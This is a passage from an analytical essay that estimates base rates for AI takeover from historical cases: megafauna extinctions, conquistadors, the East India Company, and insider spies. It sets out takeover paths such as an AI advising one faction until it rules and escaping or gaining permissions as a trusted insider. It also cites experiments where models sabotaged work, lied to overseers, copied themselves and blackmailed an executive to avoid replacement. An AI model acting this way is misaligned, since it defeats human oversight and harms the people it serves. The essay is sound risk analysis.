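This adjustment assumes that only computation limited humans. Prehistoric people also had to walk to new continents, raise children and invent spears, and more thinking would not have sped up all of these equally. The method also treats all computation as equivalent, although brains use much of theirs for seeing and for moving a body. Finally, it assumes that an AI has no effect until it matches the human total and then has the entire human effect at once, with no delay for building anything. Someone who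 believes that factories and experiments would slow an AI down should put more weight on the zero.

The speed assumption reverses the order of the takeover and extinction estimates. Over fifty years, the average for resources falls to 6.0% and the average for extinction only to 6.7%. Freitas-Groff says he gives the two approaches equal weight for resources, which halves the eventual figure. His extinction average falls by only a quarter, which suggests that the computation approach has about three-quarters of the weight there. If so, the higher fifty-year figure for extinction comes from the weighting and is not evidence that an AI would be more likely to kill people than to displace them.

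### Whether humans were responsible

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that humans caused the losses, which researchers still dispute. Climate is the main rival explanation, since the last ice age ended during the same period. Svenning and colleagues argue that it explains little, because earlier ice ages were at least as severe and did not selectively eliminate large animals. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places. In regions that no earlier human relative had reached, the well-dated extinctions came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Some species, such as the woolly mammoth, survived the end of the ice age in places and disappeared later, when the climate was fairly stable.

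Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, found that human population size predicted past mammal extinctions with 96% accuracy, while climate did no better than chance. Population and extinctions both rose over the period, so the fit alone does not prove causation, but together with the staggered dates it makes a strong case that humans caused the extinctions.

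Researchers disagree about whether humans caused the megafauna extinctions. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay on human-driven extinctions, notes that archaeological sites with megafauna remains are rare, and that one recent modelling study attributed the extinctions to climate while another attributed them to humans. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* describes the evidence for South America as inconclusive.

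The dispute over climate's role affects the estimate much less than the choice of reference class does. If climate caused half of the losses, the 50% would become 25%, and the figure averaged over apes would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Both figures would halve, whereas the choice of class changes the estimate 450-fold. Climate would have to account for nearly all of the losses to have as large an effect.

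The geography of the losses may matter more for AI. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside human relatives for a very long time, and nearly total in Australia, where *Homo sapiens* was the first to arrive. One hypothesis is that African and Asian animals had time to adapt as human hunting skills improved. An AI that became more capable over many years, while people learned to deal with it, would be more like the African case, and a sudden jump in ability would be more like the Australian one. But Svenning and colleagues say it's unclear what form the animals' adaptation took, and the more vulnerable African species may simply have died out earlier.

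### Mice, chimpanzees and culture

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from human dominance suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but never came to control what happened to them, so greater intelligence isn't enough to give one species control over another. The same intuition is behind entering zeros for the other apes.

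The mouse example is compatible with a threshold, however. Perhaps intelligence gives a species little control over others until it can accumulate knowledge across generations and use it to build technology, after which its control grows quickly. Carlsmith observes that one uneducated human without help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that it's debatable whether intelligence best explains human control. If accumulated culture explains it better, an AI that had learned from human writing would start with much of that culture. Carlsmith also notes that AI agents could form groups and use technology, as people do. The mouse example is therefore evidence against the general rule that cleverer species control less clever ones, but it doesn't show which side of a threshold an advanced AI would be on.

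### Neanderthals and other human species

Some people argue that the closest comparison is with other human species. Unlike mammoths, Neanderthals made tools and planned hunts, and they competed with *Homo sapiens* for similar food and territory. An AI that did human work might compete with people in a similar way.

The genus *Homo* has about 18 known species, but most of them had probably died out before *Homo sapiens* could have affected them, so they shouldn't be in the denominator. Every other human species still alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world has since disappeared. That is a rate of 100%, though it is unknown how much of it *Homo sapiens* caused. Counting all 18 species, and only the Neanderthals as a species whose extinction *Homo sapiens* may have helped to cause, gives 5.6%, close to the figure averaged over great apes.

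Even for the Neanderthals, the cause is unclear. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* lists four explanations that can overlap, namely chance changes in small populations, the environment, competition, and interbreeding. It models interbreeding, with repeated small immigrations of modern humans diluting the Neanderthal population until it was no longer distinct. An AI could not interbreed with people, so disappearances of this kind should not count towards the rate.

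*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the Neanderthals' range contracted and then expanded again, leaving a genetically uniform population before they disappeared. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that claims of direct confrontation remain unsubstantiated, but suggests that the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals from the best territory. If so, they could have died out without anyone intending to harm them.

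### Rivals that coexist

Another reply is that the fate of the megafauna is not typical of relations between species. Most agents with different goals settle into some arrangement short of destruction. Sometimes both sides benefit, as when gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and in turn help the wolves find rodents. Sometimes avoiding a rival is easier than fighting it, as with people and jellyfish. Most often one side ignores the other, as people ignore plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so on this view ability alone gives no reason to expect destruction.

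This is a good objection to any argument that treats conflict as the only possible outcome. But its conclusion depends on counting all species equally, and there are vastly more kinds of plankton than of mammoth. Humans are more like mammoths than plankton in that they occupy land and use resources that a powerful newcomer might want. Indifference also greatly harmed many rainforest species, whose habitat people cleared for other purposes. And an arrangement that benefits both sides can still be a takeover. Cattle are abundant, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, and people decide where cattle live and when they die.

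Biologists also disagree about how far competitors can coexist. The principle of competitive exclusion, associated with Georgy Gause, holds that two species with the same way of life cannot share a uniform environment indefinitely. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* applies it to Neanderthals and modern humans. Freitas-Groff thinks that the principle has little empirical support and that his own reference class offers some evidence against it. In any case, the needs of people and AI systems would only partly overlap, since both would need energy and land but AI systems would not need food.

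### Designing the newcomer

Carlsmith considers another disanalogy more important than the one involving mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. *Superintelligence* similarly says that "we get to make the first move". No species in Freitas-Groff's class designed its successor, so the class's rates may be too high.

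The size of the correction can't be estimated from this class, because none of its cases had a designer. A forecaster who believed that careful design would avert nine catastrophes in ten would reduce 6.25% to about 0.6%. Carlsmith says it's a further question whether people's control will be adequate, and he finds the parallels between evolution and current machine learning sobering. Both processes select for results, and neither lets anyone write a goal directly into the resulting agent. A forecaster who thinks this parallel is close should make a much smaller reduction.

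## Colonial conquest and the chartered trading companies

Human societies have conquered one another many times, and these cases resemble AI in a way that the megafauna extinctions don't, because both sides could talk, trade, and make and break promises. Writers on AI draw on two patterns. In one, a few hundred invaders take over an empire within a few years. In the other, a trading company that local rulers find useful ends up governing their territory after a century or more.

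### Conquest by a few hundred men

The best-known argument from fast conquest is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on the AI Impacts website. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies how AI may develop, wrote it to rebut a model of takeover that he thought too simple. In that model, which he describes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a new AI in a laboratory starts with very little money or other resources. To take over, it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology. He offers three sixteenth-century conquests as counterexamples.

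Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He won allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 and captured the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors.

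Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He said he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue when they met and took the emperor hostage. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and allied with some Inca generals to take the city of Cuzco. The Spaniards continued to rule through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his followers lost heart. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

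Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. In 1513 he attacked Aden, which guarded the way into the Red Sea, and failed to take it, so Kokotajlo's claim that he had completed the plan by that year is too generous. But he held Goa and Malacca, and neither plague nor civil war explains his success.

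Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. He thinks it needs an advantage in both technology and diplomatic skill, but only a modest one. To argue that equipment alone wasn't enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better, and guesses that they would have failed for lack of experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders.

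Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler defeats one rival, recruits the losers, and uses them against the next. At least 98% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was local, so comparing 500 Spaniards with several million Aztec subjects is misleading. Most of the fighting was between Mexicans, and the Spaniards ended up in power. By analogy, an AI might advise one group of people in a conflict with another and be the real ruler by the end.

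### The dispute over disease and technology

Critics, among them Matthew Barnett, replied that Old World diseases had destroyed these societies and that technology and cunning mattered much less. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards had defeated empires about 10,000 times their size, so even if disease had cut their enemies' strength by 90%, they would still have defeated empires 1,000 times their size. This assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population, but one that loses most of its officials, farmers and soldiers within a few years may lose nearly all its ability to organise a defence.

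Smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had captured their emperor and allied himself with Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state, so disease can't explain how he got that far, although it weakened their capital before the final siege. In Peru the epidemic came first and may have helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. Before reading three long histories, including a 1,400-page classic on Mexico and Peru, he posted *Predictions questions about conquistadors* to guard against reading his own view into them. Afterwards he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

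Other readers thought Kokotajlo underrated the Spaniards' technology. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses or experience of cavalry, and small groups of riders routed thousands of their troops. Inca armies did better in open battle once they were used to horses. Kokotajlo notes in reply that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards came close to destruction several times.

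If the critics are right about Mexico and Peru, the claim that a modest advantage is enough depends mainly on Afonso. His advantage was the smallest of the three, since his enemies had gunpowder and similar technology and no epidemic helped him. But Portuguese ships were better than his opponents', and his conquest was also the smallest, because he only tried to hold ports.

None of the three conquerors came close to ruling the world. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk asked why nobody has done so if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another replied that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Distance and slow communication probably explain some of this and would limit an AI much less, but no conqueror has achieved anything on the scale of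 an AI takeover.

### The expeditions that nobody remembers

Selecting on the outcome does little damage to Kokotajlo's main claim that such conquests are possible, because a single good example is enough to show that. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same examples to estimate how likely such conquests are. Suppose that 300 small expeditions set out to conquer a foreign state and 1% succeeded. History books would describe three conquests. They would describe the same three if only six expeditions had set out and half had succeeded. We can't tell from the stories alone whether the success rate was 1% or 50%.

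Kokotajlo rejects the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be others like them, and found Afonso after a short search. This is some evidence of a pattern, since three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades. But he was searching for successes, and he would probably have found another whether failures were rare or common. He also claims that the conquistadors had few failures, because the Americas had only two empires of the size that Cortés and Pizarro conquered, and there was only one Indian Ocean.

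After the talk, someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed, and he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If we count those parties as failures and Cortés and Pizarro as the only successes, the success rate is between 2 in 14 and 2 in 8, or roughly 14 to 25%. This range depends on his guess, and it would be considerably higher if we also counted as successes the dozens of lesser conquerors he says did well.

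Several Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast of Mexico in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. Four members of the party that marched inland reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He died on the way, and about half of his men reached Mexico in 1543 without having found gold or founded a colony. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado searched the south-west for rich cities from 1540 to 1542 and found none. These men had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés, but they did not find a rich, centralised empire whose ruler they could capture.

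Centralisation made the Inca empire easier to conquer, because once Pizarro had seized the emperor, he could use the empire's own chain of command. Modern societies have many centres of power, which should make them harder for an AI to capture in this way, but they also depend on shared computer networks, which the Incas didn't have.

The rate also depends on whether we count expeditions or the societies they invaded. The 14 to 25% is a rate per expedition, but the people being invaded care about whether any expedition succeeds. If ten expeditions come and each independently has a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. Resident societies were accordingly conquered much more often than individual expeditions succeeded. By 1914 European states had taken over all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. Japan and Siam also stayed independent, partly by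 adopting foreign weapons and institutions before anyone conquered them. For AI, the rate per expedition corresponds to the chance that one escaped system takes over, and the rate per society to the chance that humanity eventually loses control to some system.

### From trading partner to ruler

The English East India Company became a ruler much more slowly. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600, giving it exclusive rights to English trade in the Indian Ocean region and allowing it to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests. The political scientist Allison Stanger traces what followed in her essay "The AI Raj", part of which is reprinted in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*.

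Local rulers gained from the East India Company's presence. According to The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025), the Company built Fort St George on India's south-east coast, and the city of Madras grew around it. Indian merchants and artisans got tax exemptions, business boomed, and the rulers received part of the trade revenue. But the Company now had walls, soldiers and a town to administer, and by 1677 it also had the right to mint currency for the Crown.

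The Company's first attempt to use force on a large scale failed. From 1686 to 1690 it fought the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India, and it had to apologise and pay a fine to regain its trading rights. The Mughal empire broke up during the next century, and provincial rulers competed for what was left. The Company's soldiers were then worth hiring, and its support could decide who ruled.

In Bengal, the richest province, the ruling prince captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756, and Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it. Clive then plotted with the prince's commander, Mir Jafar, who held back much of the army at the battle of Plassey in 1757. Mir Jafar got the throne, the Company got about £2.5 million, and Clive got about £234,000. Mir Jafar now depended on the Company's troops, and when he couldn't pay for them, the Company replaced him. His successor resisted,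 and the Company defeated him and his allies in 1764.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which Stanger says had about 20 million people. The emperor received a fixed yearly payment in return, and Bengal's princes kept their titles. The Company could now use Indian taxes to buy the goods it shipped to Britain and to pay an army that conquered more territory. Other rulers accepted its troops as protection, paid for them, and surrendered land when they fell behind on payments. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, this army eventually outnumbered the British Army.

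At most of these steps, someone who could have refused had a good reason to agree. The coastal ruler wanted revenue, Mir Jafar wanted a throne, and the emperor wanted a reliable income. None of them faced a clear choice between independence and Company rule until the Company had more soldiers than any of them.

### The directors' weak grip

The Company's directors were in London, and a letter to India took about six months to arrive. A governor who asked for permission had to wait a year for the answer, so in practice he acted first and explained later. The Company also paid its staff little and let them trade on their own account, so they could make far more from a war or a change of ruler than from their salaries. Talking Points Memo notes that the battles of 1757 and 1764 allowed British men of fairly modest origins to build enormous fortunes. Economists would call this a principal-agent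 problem, in which workers have different interests from those they work for.

The directors generally preferred dividends to territory because wars were expensive, but their preference had little effect. Parliament declared in a 1784 act that conquest in India was contrary to the wishes and policy of the nation. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless conquered or annexed much of southern and northern India within seven years. The directors had lost patience with him by the time he left in 1805, but the Company kept most of the land.

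The directors often disapproved of an unauthorised war and then accepted its proceeds, so they were not simply deceived. Parliament investigated Clive in 1773 and ended by commending his services. An AI developer could be in a similar position if a system broke its instructions in a way that earned the developer a lot of money, because the developer would have the power to stop the system but a strong reason not to.

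People in Britain noticed soon after 1765 that sovereignty was passing to the Company, though Stanger's claim that few contemporaries noticed may be true of its early decades. The politician Edmund Burke called the Company "a state in the guise of a merchant" within about fifteen years. A famine in Bengal in 1770 may have killed millions while the Company went on collecting taxes. The Company then nearly went bankrupt, and in 1773 Parliament lent it money and imposed a governor-general and a supreme court. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of its political decisions. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after a large rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers.

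Britain thus took 85 years from Parliament's first intervention to regain control, and Indians did not govern themselves until 1947. Whether the East India Company is an example of successful correction depends on whose control is meant. If the Company stands for an AI system, humanity could be in the position of Britain, which had created the Company and could abolish it, or of the Indians, who had no such power.

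### Whom the Company stands for

Writers use the East India Company to make two arguments, which bear on different probabilities. In the more common one, the Company stands for the firms that build AI. Stanger argues that AI companies are taking over public functions by promising efficiency, much as the Company did, and that what once took generations now takes months. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the US government, whose staff began with access to federal payment systems and reportedly gained the ability to alter records. Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises her conclusion as a risk that democracies become permanently subordinate to unelected "digital sovereigns". According to Common Dreams, William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, thinks that big US technology companies are gathering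 similar unchecked power and that governments could still break it up but lack the nerve.

In these arguments, control stays with people, but with too few of them. If a firm used obedient AI systems to take over a government, that would be a catastrophe, but the AI would not be misaligned. A base rate from this version of the analogy therefore belongs in an estimate of the risk of dangerous concentrations of human power.

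In the less common version, the Company stands for the AI systems themselves. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay written with extensive help from AI, uses the Company to show how an agent with narrow commercial goals can end up governing once it controls money, information and force. By analogy, companies and governments would introduce AI systems to manage trade, logistics or finance, and the systems would gradually gain control over people's lives and use it to pursue whatever goals they actually had. The essay deliberately collects only precedents that caused serious harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

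The two versions can also merge in a corporation run by AI agents, where the firm and the AI system would be nearly the same thing. Apolitical reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has cited the Company as a model for legislation allowing such "non-human corporations".

The AI version is close to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humans could permanently lose influence without any AI system seeking power or any sudden jump in ability. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, soldiers and thinkers. If AI does most of that work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep people involved will lose to those that don't. Profits would then help shape policy in favour of replacing more people.

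Bengal's princes kept their titles and pensions but lost the power to decide anything. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay fairly wealthy but lose influence over the economy. The Company took power by a different mechanism, however, using armies and bribery, and it depended on Indian soldiers, bankers and tax collectors throughout. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens once such dependence ends, and they say that all past systems, even the most brutal, still relied on people.

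### Counting the companies

The English East India Company is famous because it came to rule India, but a base rate must also include the chartered companies that ruled little or no territory. The table roughly tallies sixteen well-known European trading companies chartered before 1750, with the year of each charter. It is far from complete, and the middle row involves judgement.

| What the company came to govern | Companies | Number |
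|---|---|---|
| Large territories with large populations | English East India (1600), Dutch East India (1602) | 2 |
| Large territories, but thinly populated, partly controlled or soon lost | Dutch West India (1621), New France (1627), French East India (1664), Hudson's Bay (1670) | 4 |
| Nothing, or only forts, trading posts and small colonies | Muscovy (1555), Levant (1592), Danish East India (1616), Danish West India (1671), Royal African (1672), Brandenburg African (1682), Company of Scotland (1695), South Sea (1711), Ostend (1722), Swedish East India (1731) | 10 |

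Two of the sixteen companies is 12.5%. Including the middle row makes it six, or 37.5%. Even if nobody disputed the classification, the sample is so small that the usual 95% interval for two in sixteen runs from about 2% to 38%. The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because the list is most likely to be missing small companies that soon collapsed.

In the late nineteenth century, European governments chartered another group of companies, including the British companies for North Borneo (1881), the Niger (1886), East Africa (1888) and southern Africa (1889), and the German companies for East Africa and New Guinea (both 1885). These six all governed large territories, and adding them to the two clear cases gives eight in 22, or 36%. But their charters gave them the task of governing from the beginning, so they show only how often a company that a state authorises to rule actually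 does so. Including them would roughly triple the estimate without adding any evidence on the question relevant to AI, which is how often an agent with a narrower task ends up ruling.

The sixteen cases are also not independent. The English and French companies fought each other in southern India, and the English victory is one reason the French company governed so little. The Danish and Swedish companies had to work around stronger rivals. If a forecaster applied the 12.5% to six AI companies and treated them as independent, the chance that at least one came to govern a large territory would be 1 − 0.875^6, or 55%. Competition makes that figure hard to trust, and even if it is correct, it is weak evidence about misaligned AI because it concerns rule by firms.

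The 12.5% is also hard to apply to a specific period. The English company took 165 years to reach its position in Bengal, while the Dutch company conquered islands within twenty years of its charter. Most of the others lasted decades or centuries without governing much. Someone forecasting the next ten years would have to reduce the 12.5% a lot if AI systems gained influence at the speed of a trading company, but much less if they gained it at the speed Stanger describes.

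### Conquerors who needed the conquered

Most of the conquerors had the backing of a state. Kokotajlo gives this less weight because Spain and Portugal sent few reinforcements and Cortés was acting illegally. But he accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their audiences with the Aztec and Inca rulers by claiming to represent a powerful ruler. Cortés also doubled his force by absorbing troops sent to arrest him. The East India Company had a royal charter and could call on the British navy. An escaped AI would have no country to supply it, although it might copy itself onto more machines. An AI that its developer still trusted would be in a stronger position because it could use the developer's computers and reputation.

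*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists other assumptions the comparison needs, including that attempts to align the AI have failed and that several AI systems compete. Base rates for conquest apply only once these conditions are met. Cortés arrived in Mexico wanting to conquer it, so his success can't be used to estimate how often newcomers have that aim. The trading companies are more useful for this estimate because most of them did not arrive wanting to conquer.

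Many local rulers and peoples also gained from alliance, at least for a time. The Tlaxcalans defeated an enemy who had threatened them for decades and kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke their treaties with such allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans lost their independence but still did better than most of their neighbours. Such gains help to explain why cooperation was so common. People who benefited from an AI's rise might support it for similar reasons, even if, in the long term, nobody outside the AI made important decisions.

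Conquest seldom led to extinction. The population of Mexico fell catastrophically, mainly from disease, but indigenous peoples survived there, in Peru and throughout India. Their rulers had reasons to keep them alive, though not necessarily to treat them well. The Spaniards worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, which would have been worthless without people. The East India Company needed Bengal's farmers to pay taxes and its weavers to make cloth.

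The outcome was much worse where conquerors wanted the land or its products and could do without the inhabitants. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 people of the Banda Islands, then the main source of the world's nutmeg, and brought in enslaved workers to replace them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how British settlers in Australia seized land and devastated Aboriginal communities, whose institutions they treated as negligible.

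The probability of extinction given a takeover depends heavily on whether the new rulers need the old residents. The Company's reasons for keeping the residents alive would apply to an AI only while it depended on people. After that, Banda and Australia would be closer comparisons, though even there some of the original inhabitants survived and have descendants today.

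## Spies, saboteurs and thieves among trusted staff

Unlike conquerors and invasive species, an AI system that approves payments for a bank or summarises secret files for a ministry has access because its users gave it access to do its work. Employers have long faced the risk that staff will abuse such access, and security specialists call those who do insiders. The public record of American spies is good enough for a rough estimate of how often this happens.

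### Why analysts treat AI systems as insiders

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as a trusted person whose conduct betrays that trust and could cause harm, and they argue that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Martin used to head the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute.

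Insiders can be compared on six characteristics: how deliberate the harm is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider becomes inclined to cause it, how much access the insider has, and how competent the insider is. All six also apply to AI systems, which could be worse than human insiders on some of them. Organisations buy AI systems to process large volumes of information, so they tend to give these systems broad access. An AI system's training data probably includes every publicly known insider case, which could help it avoid detection. It might also persuade a systems manager that it needs more permissions to do its job.

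In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reduce insider risk to two elements. The insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intentional. AI models increasingly have such access. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and GenAI.mil, its platform for using AI models, has reached more than 1.3 million users. For the second element, Pistillo and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which models sabotaged work, lied to their overseers, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that models that do this in adversarial tests won't necessarily do it in ordinary use.

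Martin and Mercer doubt that an AI system would turn hostile merely because its operator planned to retire it, since they think current language models lack self-awareness. Experiments that Pistillo and colleagues cite weaken this argument. Some of the models tested blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them, so a model may not need self-awareness to act against a threat to its task.

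Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, and that the risk from models may be higher because most government insider programmes define an insider as a person and so may not cover software. The comparison is convincing about access and types of damage, since an AI model and an analyst could leak the same file over the same network, but it doesn't show that they would do so equally often. Neither paper estimates a rate, and Martin and Mercer call the evidence base for both kinds of insider "flimsy".

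The word "insider" can also cause confusion about rates. Martin and Mercer note that the British authority used to apply the term only to people who exploited their access or intended to, which made insiders a small minority. In 2023 the authority extended it to everyone who has or has had authorised access. A claim that 1% of insiders steal would make sense only under the new definition.

### Counting American spies

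The United States has unusually good public records of espionage by its own citizens. The Defense Department set up a personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the centre's fourth study of the subject, describes 209 people who, according to open sources, spied, tried to spy, or committed a closely related offence. They include people who defected or died before trial, and leakers such as Edward Snowden.

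Not all of them were trusted staff. When they began, 138 held a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) and 62 did not. Herbig could not establish the status of the other nine. Some of those without a clearance passed on unclassified information, and 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. A rate for trusted staff should count only the 138.

The number of people holding clearances fell from 5.1 million to 4.5 million by October 2014, according to *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). It was just over 4 million at the end of the 2016 fiscal year (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) and 4,243,937 in October 2019, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2020). The government began collecting these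 figures systematically only in 2010, so any number for earlier decades is an assumption. The table assumes 4 million throughout.

| Period in which the spying began | Known spies with a clearance | Years | Spies per million cleared person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 33 | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 26 | 0.36 |
| Whole record | 138 | 69 | 0.50 |

For the most recent period, 4 million cleared people over 26 years makes 104 million person-years. The 37 new spies in that period work out to 0.36 per million person-years. At that rate, someone who holds a clearance for ten years would have roughly a 1 in 280,000 chance of becoming a known spy.

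The rate was more than three times higher in the 1980s. Herbig attributes much of the increase to young enlisted servicemen who tried to sell secrets and usually failed. The authorities intercepted 39% of that decade's offenders before they passed anything on. So the rate for the same class of people, doing similar jobs, differed considerably between neighbouring decades.

The denominator matters less. If only 3 million people held clearances on average after 1990, the rate would be 0.47 per million. Of the 4.2 million people ODNI counted as eligible for access in 2019, 2.9 million actually had it. Counting only them would raise the rate by about 44%.

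The definition of a spy matters much more. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted 1,485 people convicted of espionage and related offences on American soil between 1990 and 2019, or about 1 in 6.5 million people a year. That is 22 times the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, although the periods largely overlap. Herbig includes only American citizens, while most people on Cato's list were foreign-born or of unknown origin. Comparing Cato's rate with the rate of 1 in 2.8 million for people with clearances suggests that they become spies only a little more than twice as often as the general population. The real ratio is probably higher, because Cato used a broader definition.

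### What the record leaves out

Herbig expects that there are other spies whom the government has not made public or nobody has uncovered. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened. If the authorities discover one spy in three, the rate since 1990 rises to about 1.1 per million person-years, and if they discover one in ten, to 3.6. Researchers have tried to measure the detection rate for corporate fraud, but there is no comparable figure for espionage.

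Discovery can also take decades. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on Cuba. Prosecutors did not publish the charges against Velazquez until 2013. Herbig finds it heartening that only 18% of the spies who began after 1990 lasted five years or more, compared with 37% of those who began before 1980. But a spy who started in 2005 and went undetected for 20 years could not have appeared in a study that ended in 2015, so part of the improvement may only reflect the study's end date.

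The record also overstates completed espionage, because several known offenders never had a real customer. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, received a 30-year sentence for leaving secrets in a hollow tree for FBI agents posing as Russian contacts. Herbig's figures show that 28% of offenders who began after 1990 never passed anything to anyone. If that share also held for offenders with clearances, the rate of completed espionage would be about 0.26 per million.

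The rate also applies to people who had already passed a background check. Vetting might explain most of the low rate or very little of it. Estimating its effect would require knowing how many applicants the agencies rejected and why, but ODNI blacked out the percentages of denials and revocations in the public version of its report.

Firms that sell monitoring software publish surveys with far higher figures, often showing that a large share of companies had an insider incident in the past year. These figures should not go into a base rate. The firms profit from alarming results, the respondents usually aren't a random sample, and many of the incidents are careless mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person. The surveys also count companies rather than employees, so one incident at a firm of 50,000 people counts the same as one at a firm of 50. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT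 programme has collected insider cases more carefully, but it has no count of honest employees from which to calculate a rate.

### Sabotage and theft at nuclear sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. It also cites a database that attributes 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites to the guards. Both figures are shares of thefts, so we can't infer from them what share of nuclear workers or guards steal.

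Bunn and Sagan also mention something closer to a rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. The 24 sites include only those where such acts occurred. Calculating a rate per worker would require the number of staff at every site, and they don't give that.

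Invented staff numbers can still illustrate how far this rate might be from the espionage rate. If 100 sites had 1,000 workers each, seven years would make 700,000 person-years, and the rate would be about 46 acts per million person-years. With 5,000 workers at each site, it would be about 9 per million, still some 25 times the espionage rate since 1990.

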